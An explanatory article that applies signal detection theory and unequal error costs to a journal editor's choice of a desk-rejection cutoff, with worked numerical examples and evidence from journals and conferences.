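# Choosing a Desk-Rejection Cutoff: Unequal Error Costs and Noisy, Normally Distributed Signals

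## What a desk-rejection cutoff decides

Desk rejection is an editor's decision to reject a manuscript without sending it to outside reviewers. Many scholarly journals and some large conferences do this. The editor has little time and little information, and must set a cutoff for how good a paper has to look to go on to review. Choosing that cutoff well is an old problem in statistics. It has an exact answer if the editor can say how common good papers are, how well a quick look tells them from bad ones, and how bad it is to reject a good paper compared with sending a bad one to review.

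### The desk screen

Screening usually starts with a check of form. *Opening the black box* (Walshe and Ashby, 2025) describes the process at the medical journal *Palliative Medicine*. Staff first spend up to four days checking that the files are complete and readable. Five screening editors then consider whether the paper fits the journal's aims, adds to current scholarship, and is clear and methodologically sound enough to go further. They aim to finish within three weeks, and they decline around two-thirds of manuscripts.

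Most of those three weeks is waiting, since the editors have other jobs and screen in the evenings and at weekends. The reading can be short. In *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, Reiter, an editor at the computational linguistics journal TACL, says that judging a paper's content takes 10 to 15 minutes. Jawaid and Jawaid (2019) report in *Common reasons for not accepting manuscripts for further processing after editor's triage* that the editors of the *Pakistan Journal of Medical Sciences* most often decide from the abstract and read the full manuscript only in a few cases. In *On being an editor*, the earth scientist who writes Clean Lab Chronicles describes reading the cover letter, abstract and introduction, often skipping to the discussion and conclusions, and looking at the methods or results only if something is unclear.

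Some desk rejections involve hardly any judgement. A paper that uses the wrong template, or reveals its authors' names to reviewers who should not know them, breaks a rule, so no cutoff is needed. For its 2026 meeting, CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, added a separate "assisted" desk rejection for papers with problems such as far too little data or a very small contribution for their length. CHI 2026 (2025) required two associate chairs to agree on each case before it went to more senior chairs, and set the test as whether a paper was "so far from acceptable as to make external reviews unnecessary". A cutoff governs this kind of decision, in which editors judge quality on partial evidence. The American Economic Review's *Editorial Policy* refers more explicitly to probability, allowing editors to return a paper without review partly on its "expected probability of meeting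 the standards" of the journal.

Desk-rejection rates vary widely. Amel-Zadeh and Laine (2026), in *Editors' report on the year 2025*, count 591 desk rejections among 761 first decisions at the *European Accounting Review*, or 77.7%. They expect the final figure to be about 74%, because about 41 papers were still awaiting a decision. Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 87% on 780 submissions, and 91% for the first half of 2026. CHI's rate is much lower. The subcommittee counts in Mayer, Freeman and Zaga's *Insights Into the Papers Track (Assisted) Desk Rejections* add up to 485 ordinary and 492 assisted desk rejections, together about 14.5% of the conference's 6,730 submissions.

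These rates depend on the quality of submissions as well as the cutoff, so they don't measure strictness alone. A journal can reject 87% because its cutoff is high or because most submissions are poor. At *Cyberpsychology*, submissions rose by 55% in a year while the number sent to reviewers rose by 8%, and the editors attributed this to a weaker mix of papers.

The choice at the desk is also narrower than authors tend to feel it is. The editor chooses between rejecting and reviewing; acceptance is a separate and later decision. Of the 169 papers that got past the desk at the *European Accounting Review* in 2025, the journal rejected 89 after review, offered the other 80 some form of revision, and accepted none outright. CHI accepted 1,702 papers in the end, as Bozzon, Kosch and colleagues (2026), in *Papers Chairs' Welcome*, report, which is roughly three in ten of those that survived the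 desk. (The life-science journal *eLife* is an exception. It publishes the papers it reviews along with the reviews, so when its editors sent 1,013 of 2,853 submissions to review in 2025, a figure from Rodgers and Pattinson, they were in effect choosing what to publish.)

Sending a paper to reviewers provides more information about it, but takes their effort and delays the decision. Authors at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* wait an average of 5.4 days for a rejection without review and 35.0 days for a decision after review, according to JCI's *Journal metrics* (2026).

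### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose that every submission is either good or bad, where "good" means that a full and careful review would find it worth publishing. Real papers vary by degrees, but two categories keep the arithmetic simple. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) makes the same simplification. In its model, each paper has quality 0 or 1, and the journal receives a noisy signal of that quality and accepts the papers whose signal reaches a threshold. Desk rejection has the same structure, except that the journal sends those papers to review instead of accepting them. Since a good or bad paper can be either sent to review or rejected, there are four possible outcomes.

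| | The paper is good | The paper is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Editor rejects at the desk** | Wrongful rejection | Correct rejection |
| **Editor passes to review** | Correct pass | Wrongful pass |

A wrongful rejection loses the journal a paper it would have wanted, while a wrongful pass uses reviewers' time on a paper they will turn down. An editor could avoid all wrongful rejections by passing every paper, or all wrongful passes by rejecting every paper, but would then make the other error as often as possible.

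An editor who could see quality directly would make neither error. Editors can't, and *Desk Rejection Decisions*, by Künzli, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues, gives some direct evidence of how far they are from doing so. The three co-editors-in-chief of the *International Journal of Public Health* independently judged the same 30 submissions. They rejected 47%, 80% and 60% of them, and all three agreed on only 13 papers.

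Part of that disagreement is a difference in strictness. If the three editors had formed identical impressions and differed only in where they drew the line, every paper that the strictest editor passed would also have passed the other two. Given their rejection rates, they would then have agreed on 20 papers. If their decisions had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 8. They actually agreed on 13, so their impressions had something in common but also differed a good deal. Thirty papers at one journal is a small sample, and two of the editors were making mock decisions with nothing at stake. Agreement also wouldn't establish accuracy, since three editors can share a prejudice. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a quick read reveals a paper's quality.

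### Signals, bell curves and Φ

We assume that an editor can express their overall impression of a paper as one number, the signal x, which is higher for more promising work. The signal is noisy, meaning that two equally good papers can get different numbers, perhaps because one has a clumsy abstract or the editor knows its subfield less well.

If the editor scored thousands of good papers in this way, the scores would probably bunch around an average and thin out on either side. The standard mathematical description of that pattern is the normal distribution, a symmetrical, bell-shaped curve defined by its mean and standard deviation. The mean is the centre of the curve. The standard deviation, which measures the curve's width, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, or loosely, how far a typical score lies from the mean. About 68% of a normal population falls within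 one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. The height of the curve at z standard deviations from the mean is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so each further standard deviation reduces the height by a larger factor.

To work with a cutoff, one needs to know what share of a population lies below a given point. The function Φ (the Greek capital phi) gives it. Φ(z) is the share of a normal population that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean:

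- Φ(0) = 0.500, since half the population is below the mean
- Φ(0.5) = 0.691
- Φ(1) = 0.841
- Φ(2) = 0.977

Because the bell curve is symmetrical, Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z), so about 15.9% of the population lies more than one standard deviation below the mean. For a population with mean m and standard deviation s, the share below a cutoff t is Φ((t − m)/s). Φ has no simple exact formula, but any spreadsheet can compute it, for example with NORM.S.DIST(z, TRUE) in Excel.

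The signals of bad papers and good papers can be drawn as two normal curves on the same axis. The curves have the same width and overlap, with the good papers' curve further to the right. The cutoff is a vertical line, and the editor rejects everything to the left of it. The area under the good curve to the left of the line is the share of good papers wrongly rejected, and the area under the bad curve to the right of the line is the share of bad papers wrongly passed. Moving the line to the right increases the first share and reduces the second, and moving it to the left does the reverse, so the editor can't reduce both by moving the line as long as the curves stay where they are.

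The running example is a journal that receives 1,000 submissions, of which 200 are good and 800 are bad. Each wrongful rejection causes the journal a loss of 6 units, and each wrongful pass causes a loss of 1.

Suppose also, for the sake of illustration, that the means of the two curves are one standard deviation apart. A cutoff halfway between them is half a standard deviation below the good mean, so it rejects Φ(−0.5), or 30.9%, of the good papers. By symmetry it passes 30.9% of the bad ones. Here is the same calculation for that cutoff and two others:

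| Position of the cutoff | Good papers wrongfully rejected | Bad papers wrongfully passed | Total sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean of the bad papers | 32 | 400 | 568 |
| Halfway between the means | 62 | 247 | 385 |
| At the mean of the good papers | 100 | 127 | 227 |

Moving the cutoff from the halfway point down to the mean for bad papers saves 30 good papers but sends reviewers another 153 bad ones. Moving it up by the same distance spares reviewers 120 bad papers but rejects 38 more good ones. Which of these three cutoffs is best depends on how bad each kind of error is, and some other cutoff may be better than all three.

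### Why a normal curve

The usual argument for the normal distribution is that an overall impression is the sum of many small ones, such as the title, the clarity of the first page, the size of the sample, and whether the references look current. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small and roughly independent quantities is approximately normal, whatever their individual distributions, provided that no single one dominates. This is also why human heights and repeated measurements of the same object tend to follow a bell curve.

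A normally distributed signal is a reasonable first model, but it is still an assumption. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) makes a similar assumption about the decision to accept. In its model, the editor sees each paper's true quality, a number between 0 and 1, with normal noise added and cut off at both ends of the scale. This makes the model tractable, but real editors' impressions may not follow that distribution.

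Normal curves probably don't fit the signals in at least two places. First, a single finding is sometimes enough to reject a paper. *Cyberpsychology* turned down 9% of its 2025 submissions over problems with hallucinated references (citations, typically produced by AI tools, to works that don't exist), and a paper like that fails however good the rest of it looks. Second, Reiter, who has had papers unfairly desk-rejected, thinks that interdisciplinary or radically different papers are more likely than incremental ones to fail a screen for content, even though they may be more useful. If so, a cluster of good papers has low signals, and the lower tail of the curve for good papers is fatter than that of a normal curve.

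### Where the theory comes from

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the best way to decide between two fully specified hypotheses when the evidence is uncertain. If you fix how often you are willing to make one of the errors, the rule that makes the other error least often compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and decides by whether the ratio exceeds a set value. For two normal curves of equal width, that ratio rises steadily with x, so the editor needs only a single cutoff on the signal.

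Personnel psychologists studied the same problem in hiring. In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that give the share of new hires who will turn out satisfactory, based on the share of satisfactory people among the applicants, the correlation between the test and later performance, and the fraction of applicants hired. The tables assume normal distributions throughout. They show that even a weak test can be worth using if the employer hires only a small fraction of applicants.

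The vocabulary of signals and noise comes from radar, where an operator has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft or just interference. Wesley Peterson, Theodore Birdsall and William Fox set out the general theory in 1954, and psychologists soon applied it to human perception. The standard account is David Green and John Swets's 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Green and Swets complained that older experiments on perception had mixed up how well a person can tell a signal from noise with how willing that person is to answer "yes". In the picture of two curves, the distance between the curves shows the person's ability, and the position of the line shows their willingness. An editor who rejects too many good papers may have a problem with either. The editor can simply decide to move the cutoff, but needs better information about the papers to move the curves further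 apart.

The same two curves apply to a funder sifting grant applications, a company shortlisting job applicants from their CVs, or a factory testing parts with an imperfect gauge. These cases differ mostly in their numbers, though a factory can measure a sample of its rejected parts properly, while a journal rarely finds out what reviewers would have thought of the papers it desk-rejected.

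## Putting a price on each error

In the running example, a wrongful rejection has a cost of 6 units and a wrongful pass has a cost of 1. An editor can derive such costs from simpler quantities by considering what happens to a paper after it passes the desk. Sending it to reviewers has a cost, and reviewers make mistakes, so a good paper that passes has only a chance of being published.

### From review to the two costs

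Take desk rejection as the zero point, where the journal gains nothing from the paper and spends nothing more on it. Reviewing a paper costs r, whatever its quality. Reviewers accept a good paper with probability h and a bad one with probability f. A published good paper is worth V, and a published bad one does harm D. On average, then:

- passing a good paper gains hV − r
- passing a bad paper loses r + fD

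An editor who rejects a good paper gives up the gain, so C_R = hV − r. An editor who passes a bad paper incurs the loss, so C_A = r + fD. Both costs are relative to the correct decision for that kind of paper, so correct decisions cost nothing. C_R already includes the cost of reviewing good papers, so adding it again would count it twice.

In the running example, r = 0.8, h = 0.5, V = 13.6, f = 0.05 and D = 4, so C_R = 0.5 × 13.6 − 0.8 = 6 and C_A = 0.8 + 0.05 × 4 = 1. The review accounts for four-fifths of the cost of a wrongful pass, and bad papers that get published account for only a fifth.

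That review cost includes the work of finding reviewers. Ansell and Samuels (2021), in *Desk Rejecting*, report that at *Comparative Political Studies*, which they edit, they have to ask five people to get three reviews. Securing the reviewers typically takes two weeks, and many papers need more than ten requests. Some of this effort benefits authors, who get comments on their work. Reiter at first doubted desk rejection for that reason, but came to think that journals owe no feedback on papers written by a language model or sent in to pad a CV. Ansell and Samuels write more bluntly that journals "are not in the business of providing peer review to anyone who submits". An editor who disagrees can subtract the value of the comments from r.

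### The break-even probability

Say the editor thinks that a paper has probability p of being good. Rejecting it has an expected cost of pC_R, and passing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_A. The two are equal when

p* = C_A / (C_A + C_R)

and the editor should pass any paper whose chance of being good is higher than p*. In the running example p* is 1/7, or about 14%. The editor should therefore review a paper even when it is five times as likely to be bad as good.

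Only the ratio of the costs matters for this decision. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by C_A gives p* = 1/(1 + C_R/C_A), so costs of 60 and 10 lead to the same choices as costs of 6 and 1. The editor only has to decide how many bad papers they would send to review to save one good one, which is six here, and doesn't need to put a money value on a paper. The absolute size of the costs matters for other questions, such as how much to spend on a better screen.

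We can also use these prices to compare the three cutoffs in the earlier table. With 200 good papers and 800 bad ones, passing everything costs 800 and rejecting everything costs 1,200. The cutoff at the mean of the bad papers costs about 590, the halfway cutoff about 617, and the cutoff at the mean of the good papers about 727. The most lenient of the three therefore has the lowest cost, though some other cutoff may cost less.

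Unreliable review changes the loss from each error. When reviewers would probably have rejected a good paper, the editor loses less by rejecting it at the desk. The table keeps r, V and D fixed and varies only the reviewers' reliability.

| Reviewers | h | f | C_R | C_A | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 1 | 0 | 12.8 | 0.8 | 6% |
| As in the running example | 0.5 | 0.05 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
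| Accept fewer good papers | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2.6 | 1 | 28% |
| Accept a quarter of all papers at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 41% |

If h fell below r/V, which is about 6% here, C_R would be negative, and even a paper certain to be good wouldn't be worth reviewing. So an editor who distrusts the journal's reviewers has a reason to send them fewer papers. This holds even if the editor's own quick reading is no better, because a poor signal at the desk doesn't make the later review more useful.

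### The same problem in medicine

Doctors face a choice with the same structure, which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer analyzed in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor who suspects a disease can treat it, withhold treatment, or first order a test, which may be inaccurate, expensive or risky. Pauker and Kassirer derived two probabilities of disease that separate these options. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two, where the result could change the decision.

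For a journal, publishing corresponds to treating and peer review corresponds to the test. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas for both thresholds that include the cost of the test. In the editor's symbols, their testing threshold is

(r + fD) / (hV + fD)

which is the same as p*, as substituting the expressions for C_R and C_A confirms. A dearer test raises this threshold and lowers the upper one, so fewer patients, or papers, fall in the range where testing pays.

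The upper threshold is ((1 − f)D − r) / ((1 − f)D + (1 − h)V), which is 28% in the running example. By this formula, the journal should publish without review any paper with more than a 28% chance of being good, because review would reject half the good papers and publishing a bad one does little harm. Hardly any journal would do this, partly because review also improves papers and gives readers some confidence in them, which the formula leaves out. But an editor who finds 28% absurd may also think that D is well above 4. For the upper threshold to reach 90%, D would have to be about 73, and p* would then rise to about 43%. Even a journal that would never publish without review can therefore use the upper threshold to check its inputs.

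Medicine also offers a warning about naming a threshold by feel. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed attempts to find the probability of tuberculosis at which doctors should start treatment when no further test is available. Most physicians said that they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%, while calculations from the harms and benefits gave around 2% to 3%. The doctors' estimates of the individual risks were close to those in the literature, so the gap seems to arise when people combine the risks in their heads. It could also be that the calculation omits something doctors care about. In a Rwandan study, including costs and the regret of having harmed someone by treating them unnecessarily raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% that the doctors gave by intuition. An editor asked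 for a break-even probability could easily be off by as much, in either direction. (It is also possible to infer an editor's costs from past decisions, which is a separate exercise.)

### Whose costs count

So far the costs have belonged to nobody in particular. Different people bear them, though, and the break-even probability depends on who is included.

A journal that doesn't pay its reviewers may leave their time out of r and count only its own handling of the paper. If that makes r = 0.2, then C_R rises to 6.6, C_A falls to 0.4, and p* drops from 14% to about 6%. Reviewers would choose a higher r, because they supply the time and get little of the benefit. Doubling r from 0.8 to 1.6 lowers C_R to 5.2, raises C_A to 1.8, and raises p* to about 26%. An editor's concern for the journal's reputation affects V and D.

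The effect of desk rejection on authors is harder to judge, and contributors to a political science symposium disagreed about it. Ansell and Samuels argue that desk rejection is a good use of authors' time because it spares them months of waiting on a paper that has no chance. They were answering an article against desk rejection by James Gibson, who responded in *Best Practices for the Use of Desk Rejects* (2021) that authors may be better judges than editors of how to use their own time.

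Ansell and Samuels are right about hopeless papers, but the cutoff mostly matters for papers that aren't hopeless. In the running example, a paper exactly at the break-even point has a 1/7 chance of being good, so its chance of acceptance after review is 1/7 × 0.5 + 6/7 × 0.05, or about 11%. Many authors would probably take that chance at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, where review adds about a month, but they might not if review took half a year. An author also gains when their bad paper is accepted by luck, which everybody else counts as harm, so authors as a group will tend to want a lower cutoff than reviewers or readers do.

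Gibson had also suggested that journals charge for submissions and pay their reviewers. This would shift much of r from reviewers to authors. Ansell and Samuels object that many scholars, especially graduate students and those outside wealthy countries, could not afford the fees.

### When a rejected paper appears elsewhere

How much readers lose when a journal rejects a good paper depends mainly on what happens to the paper next. If another journal publishes it, readers still get the paper, but later and perhaps in a less visible place.

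Let W be what a good paper is worth to readers and the field if this journal rejects it, after allowing for delay and for the work of reviewers elsewhere. A paper that passes the desk and then fails review also ends up being worth W. Passing it therefore gains h(V − W) − r, and this replaces the earlier expression for C_R. If the paper keeps half its value, so that W = 6.8, C_R falls from 6 to 2.6 and the break-even probability doubles to 28%. C_R reaches zero when the paper would lose only about 12% of its value by going elsewhere. (Bad papers also get second chances. If another journal would publish the bad paper anyway, rejecting it prevents less harm, and C_A falls too.)

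*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (Paine and Fox, 2018) used an author survey covering 10,580 published ecology papers and found that each rejection added 234 days to the time before publication. That average includes rejections after review, so a desk rejection alone probably adds less. If a good paper loses value at 10% a year, a 234-day delay reduces its value by 0.87 units. Another round of review at the next journal adds a loss of 0.8, for a total of 1.67, which makes C_R about 0.04. An editor who cared only about the field as a whole, and was sure that the next journal would take the paper, would have almost no reason to review it.

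This can't work as a general policy, because W exists only if other journals are willing to review what this one rejects. Some rejected papers are also never published. Ansell and Samuels traced 874 submissions from 2013 and 2014 and, nearly seven years later, found no journal publication for 40.5% of the papers they had desk-rejected. The good ones were presumably published more often, but nobody knows how much more often.

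It is also unclear whether rejection improves a paper. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Mapping the flow of rejected manuscripts* (2012) describes a study led by Calcagno in which previously rejected articles received more citations than those published at the first attempt. Calcagno took this as a sign that peer review was working. Paine and Fox, however, found that rejected papers that moved to a journal of similar standing received 16.3% fewer citations than first-attempt papers in the same journal and year. Even if Calcagno is right, that is little help to an author rejected at the desk, who receives no reviews.

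### The papers that matter most

Treating a wrongful rejection as only a delay is harder to justify if a few papers are worth far more than the rest. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015), Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero examined what happens to such papers. Phys.org summarised the study in *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014).

They followed 1,008 manuscripts that authors submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946. At least one of the three desk-rejected 722 of the manuscripts. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected manuscripts, or 80%. (The study's abstract gives 808 published articles in all, which is 11 fewer than 62 and 757 add up to.)

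On average, accepted papers later received the most citations, papers rejected after review received fewer, and desk-rejected papers received the fewest. Among both accepted and rejected papers, those with lower reviewer scores also tended to receive fewer citations. But the three journals had rejected all of the 14 most-cited papers, roughly the top 2%, and had desk-rejected 12 of them.

Fourteen papers are too few to show that the editors were worse than chance at spotting the best work. They desk-rejected about 72% of all the manuscripts, so if desk rejection had nothing to do with later citations, we would expect them to have desk-rejected about 10 of the 14 most-cited papers. The journals accepted fewer than 8% of the papers that were eventually published, so a random draw of 14 would contain no accepted paper about a third of the time. Still, the study gives no sign that the editors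 could pick out the most-cited papers.

Editors elsewhere have done well by the same measure. At *Comparative Political Studies*, accepted papers averaged 6.4 citations, papers rejected after review 2.3, and desk-rejected papers 1.3, counting unpublished papers as zero. Only 5.1% of the desk-rejected papers received more citations than the average accepted one. In Paine and Fox's survey, 3.8% of rejected papers received more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. But these percentages count every mistake equally, so a journal could have a very low error rate and still lose most of the value in its submissions.

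Citations are also a doubtful measure of value. In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014), executive editor of *The BMJ*, pointed out that its research editors don't select for citations. They look for qualities such as potential impact on clinical practice and breadth of interest, so they could have been right to reject a paper that later became highly cited. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) notes that highly technical articles tend to attract fewer citations even when their scientific value is greater.

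Paine and Fox describe further problems with comparing accepted and rejected papers. Publication in a prominent journal brings a paper extra citations, which makes the rejected papers look worse than they were. Revision after rejection makes them look better than the version the editor saw. *The BMJ*'s editors would have struggled to select for citations in any case. In a study presented at the Peer Review Congress, ten of them tried to sort manuscripts into categories by future citations, and nine put no more than half of the manuscripts in the right category.

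Still, good papers probably differ a lot in value. Reiter says that a paper that wins an outstanding-paper award is 100 times as useful as a so-so one, and that a paper of lasting importance is 100 times as useful again. These are guesses, but even a much smaller gap changes the running example a lot. Suppose that two of the 200 good papers are each worth 100 times as much as each of the others, and that the average is still 13.6. Each of the 198 ordinary good papers is then worth 6.8 and each of the two great ones is worth 683, so the two great papers account for half of the total value. A journal that gets nothing from a paper it rejects loses 2.6 by desk-rejecting an ordinary good paper and 341 by desk-rejecting a great one.

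All 14 of the top papers in Siler, Lee and Bero's study were published somewhere, so they weren't lost to medicine. But under the same assumptions as before, a 234-day delay to a paper worth 683 reduces its value by about 44 units. After allowing for the even chance that reviewers would have rejected the paper anyway, and for the cost of reviewing it, C_R is about 21, even if the only losses are time and another round of review.

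The editor can't tell in advance which papers these are, so V has to be an average. The editor should average over the good papers near the cutoff, since a small change in the cutoff affects only those. If important papers usually look impressive at first sight, few will be near the cutoff, and V should be lower than the average for all good papers. If they tend to look odd, as Reiter suspects of radical and interdisciplinary work, V should be higher. Doubling V to 27.2 would raise C_R to 12.8 and cut the break-even probability to about 7%.

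## Calculating the best cutoff

Once an editor has decided how bad each type of error is, only the cutoff is left to choose. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) sets up the problem for journals in much the same way. The editor quickly scores each paper, rejects those below a threshold, and picks the threshold that minimises expected loss. When the signals of good and bad papers are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a short formula gives the best cutoff.

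### Deriving the rule

Let μ_G and μ_B be the mean signals of good and bad papers, and σ the standard deviation that both groups share. With a cutoff at t, the editor rejects a fraction Φ((t − μ_G)/σ) of the good papers and passes a fraction 1 − Φ((t − μ_B)/σ) of the bad ones. A fraction π of submissions is good, so the expected loss per submission is

L(t) = π C_R Φ((t − μ_G)/σ) + (1 − π) C_A [1 − Φ((t − μ_B)/σ)]

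The first term is the loss from wrongful rejections and the second is the loss from wrongful passes.

Suppose that the editor raises the cutoff by a tiny amount. The papers in a thin strip just above the old cutoff now fail. The number of good papers in that strip is proportional to π f_G(t), where f_G(t) is the height of the good papers' curve at t, and the number of bad papers is proportional to (1 − π) f_B(t). Each good paper in the strip adds C_R to the loss and each bad one takes C_A off it, so the slope of the loss is

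dL/dt = π C_R f_G(t) − (1 − π) C_A f_B(t)

At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

f_G(t) / f_B(t) = (1 − π) C_A / (π C_R) = k

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often good papers produce the signal t with how often bad papers do. The right side, k, is the weighted odds. It equals the odds that a submission is bad before anyone looks at it, multiplied by the cost of a wrongful pass relative to that of a wrongful rejection. The editor should pass a paper when its likelihood ratio exceeds k.

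On a graph, the best cutoff is where the two curves cross when each is multiplied by its group's share and error cost. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* uses the same construction to compare animals' choices with the best possible ones.

For two normal curves of equal width, most of the terms in the likelihood ratio cancel, leaving

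f_G(x) / f_B(x) = exp[(μ_G − μ_B)(x − m) / σ²]

where m = (μ_G + μ_B)/2 is the midpoint between the two means. Setting this equal to k and taking logarithms gives the best cutoff:

t* = m + σ² ln k / (μ_G − μ_B)

The likelihood ratio rises with x, so the loss falls until the cutoff reaches t* and rises after that, which confirms that t* is a minimum. The formula is simpler if the cutoff is measured from the midpoint in standard deviations, with c = (t − m)/σ and d = (μ_G − μ_B)/σ:

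c* = ln k / d

This derivation finds the best single cutoff, but it doesn't rule out a better rule of another kind, such as passing papers in two separate ranges of the signal. Fox gives a short proof that no better rule exists, which Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, applies to listeners who must say whether they heard a tone. For the editor, the proof considers each value of the signal separately. Passing the papers at a given value avoids an expected loss of π C_R f_G and adds one of (1 − π) C_A f_B, so the editor should pass them if the loss avoided is larger and reject them otherwise. Any other rule does worse at some value of the signal and better at none. The proof works for curves of any shape. Assuming normal curves of equal width only adds the guarantee that the signals worth passing are all those above a single point.

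### Rarity and cost pull in opposite directions

If k = 1, then ln k = 0 and the best cutoff is the midpoint. A larger k moves the cutoff up, and a smaller k moves it down. For a given k, the cutoff moves farther from the midpoint when the signal is weak (small d) than when it is strong.

The logarithm also splits k into two parts that simply add. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, write the best criterion in this form, which for the editor becomes

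c* = [ln((1 − π)/π) + ln(C_A/C_R)] / d

In the running example, bad papers outnumber good ones by four to one, which contributes ln 4 = +1.386. A wrongful pass costs a sixth as much as a wrongful rejection, which contributes ln(1/6) = −1.792. The sum is −0.405 because the rarity of good papers favors a strict cutoff, but the unequal costs favor a lenient one slightly more.

An editor who considers only one of these does badly. Many classification methods aim to minimize the number of errors, as *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) notes, which amounts to treating the two costs as equal. With d = 1, an editor who did this would use a cutoff of +1.386 and make only 186 errors on 1,000 papers. But 162 of those errors would be wrongful rejections, and the total cost would be 998, compared with 800 for passing every paper.

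The opposite mistake is to weight the error rates by their costs but ignore how many papers of each kind there are. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives this weighting as a variant of the usual objective. This variant puts the cutoff at −1.792, where the editor passes 90% of the bad papers and the cost is 735.

Airport baggage screeners face a similar conflict. Weapons are rare, which is a reason to require strong evidence before calling for a search, but missing a bomb is disastrous, which is a reason to search on weak evidence. Landy uses this example in *Signal Detection Theory* and adds that people seem ill-equipped to choose the best criterion when one category is much rarer than the other. Editors therefore have good reason to calculate the cutoff at least once, even if they then screen by feel.

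### The same rule as a probability

The likelihood-ratio rule is equivalent to passing a paper when its probability of being good is higher than the break-even probability p*. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a paper is good after the editor has seen its signal are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × [f_G(x) / f_B(x)]

At the cutoff, the likelihood ratio equals k. Multiplying the prior odds by k cancels the shares and leaves posterior odds of C_A/C_R, or a probability of p*. In the running example, the prior odds are 1/4 and the likelihood ratio at the cutoff is 2/3, so the posterior odds are 1/6 and the probability is 1/7.

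These probabilities can be low. With d = 1, a paper at the midpoint has a 20% chance of being good, and a paper one standard deviation above the midpoint has only a 40% chance. An editor who sent out for review only papers that were more likely good than not would reject many that looked well above average.

The probability form is convenient when a model or a person can estimate p directly, since it doesn't require a normal signal. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, apply it to kidneys from deceased donors. A kidney is normally offered to patients on a waiting list in order of priority, but one that is hard to place may deteriorate before anyone accepts it. They set the cost of needlessly bypassing the list at half the cost of following it for a hard-to-place kidney. The list should then be followed if the kidney's chance of acceptance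 within the first 100 offers is at least 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds.

Their system also estimates a range for each probability and makes a recommendation only if the whole range falls on one side of the threshold. It made a recommendation in 93.5% of cases and deferred the rest for a closer look. Similarly, an editor who puts a paper's chance of being good between 20% and 50% could send it to review without thinking further, because the whole range is above 1/7. A second opinion is worth having only when the range includes 1/7.

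### The running example

With 20% good papers, costs of 6 and 1, and a separation of d = 1, the weighted odds are k = (0.8 × 1)/(0.2 × 6) = 2/3 and the best cutoff is c* = ln(2/3) = −0.405. This is about 0.4 standard deviations below the midpoint between the two means, just above the mean of the bad papers. If bad papers averaged 50 out of 100 and good papers 60, each with a standard deviation of 10, the cutoff would be 50.9.

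The editor then rejects Φ(−0.905) = 18% of the good papers and passes 1 − Φ(0.095) = 46% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 submissions, 533 go to review, of which 163 are good. The expected loss is

0.2 × 6 × 0.183 + 0.8 × 1 × 0.462 = 0.589 per submission

or 589 for the whole pile. That is 211 less than passing everything. It is also only about 1 less than the cost of the most lenient cutoff in the first section's table, the one at the mean of the bad papers.

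The difference is so small because the loss curve is flat near its lowest point. Misplacing the cutoff by a quarter of a standard deviation adds about 10 units of loss over 1,000 papers, and half a standard deviation adds between 30 and 45. An editor therefore doesn't need precise inputs, but does need to avoid large mistakes such as ignoring the error costs.

### When good papers become rarer

If the share of good papers falls from 20% to 10% and nothing else changes, the weighted odds rise to k = (0.9 × 1)/(0.1 × 6) = 1.5, and the best cutoff moves from −0.405 to +0.405. The loss per submission is 0.526 if the editor keeps the old cutoff and 0.442 with the new one. On 1,000 papers, the stricter cutoff rejects 28 more good papers, which adds 168 to the total loss, but sends reviewers 252 fewer bad ones, which subtracts 252, so the total loss falls by 84.

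The table gives the best cutoff for other shares, with the same costs and separation.

| Share of good papers | k | Best cutoff c* | Good papers rejected | Bad papers passed | Submissions sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | −1.79 | 1% | 90% | 95% |
| 30% | 0.39 | −0.94 | 7% | 67% | 75% |
| 20% | 0.67 | −0.41 | 18% | 46% | 53% |
| 10% | 1.50 | +0.41 | 46% | 18% | 22% |
| 5% | 3.17 | +1.15 | 74% | 5% | 6% |

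The break-even probability is 1/7 in every row, but how good a paper must look to reach it changes. When only 10% of submissions are good, a paper at the old cutoff has a 7% chance of being good instead of 14%, so an editor who keeps that cutoff has in effect lowered the journal's standard. Researchers who submit good papers may find the higher cutoff unfair, since their chance of desk rejection rises from 18% to 46% solely because of what other people submitted.

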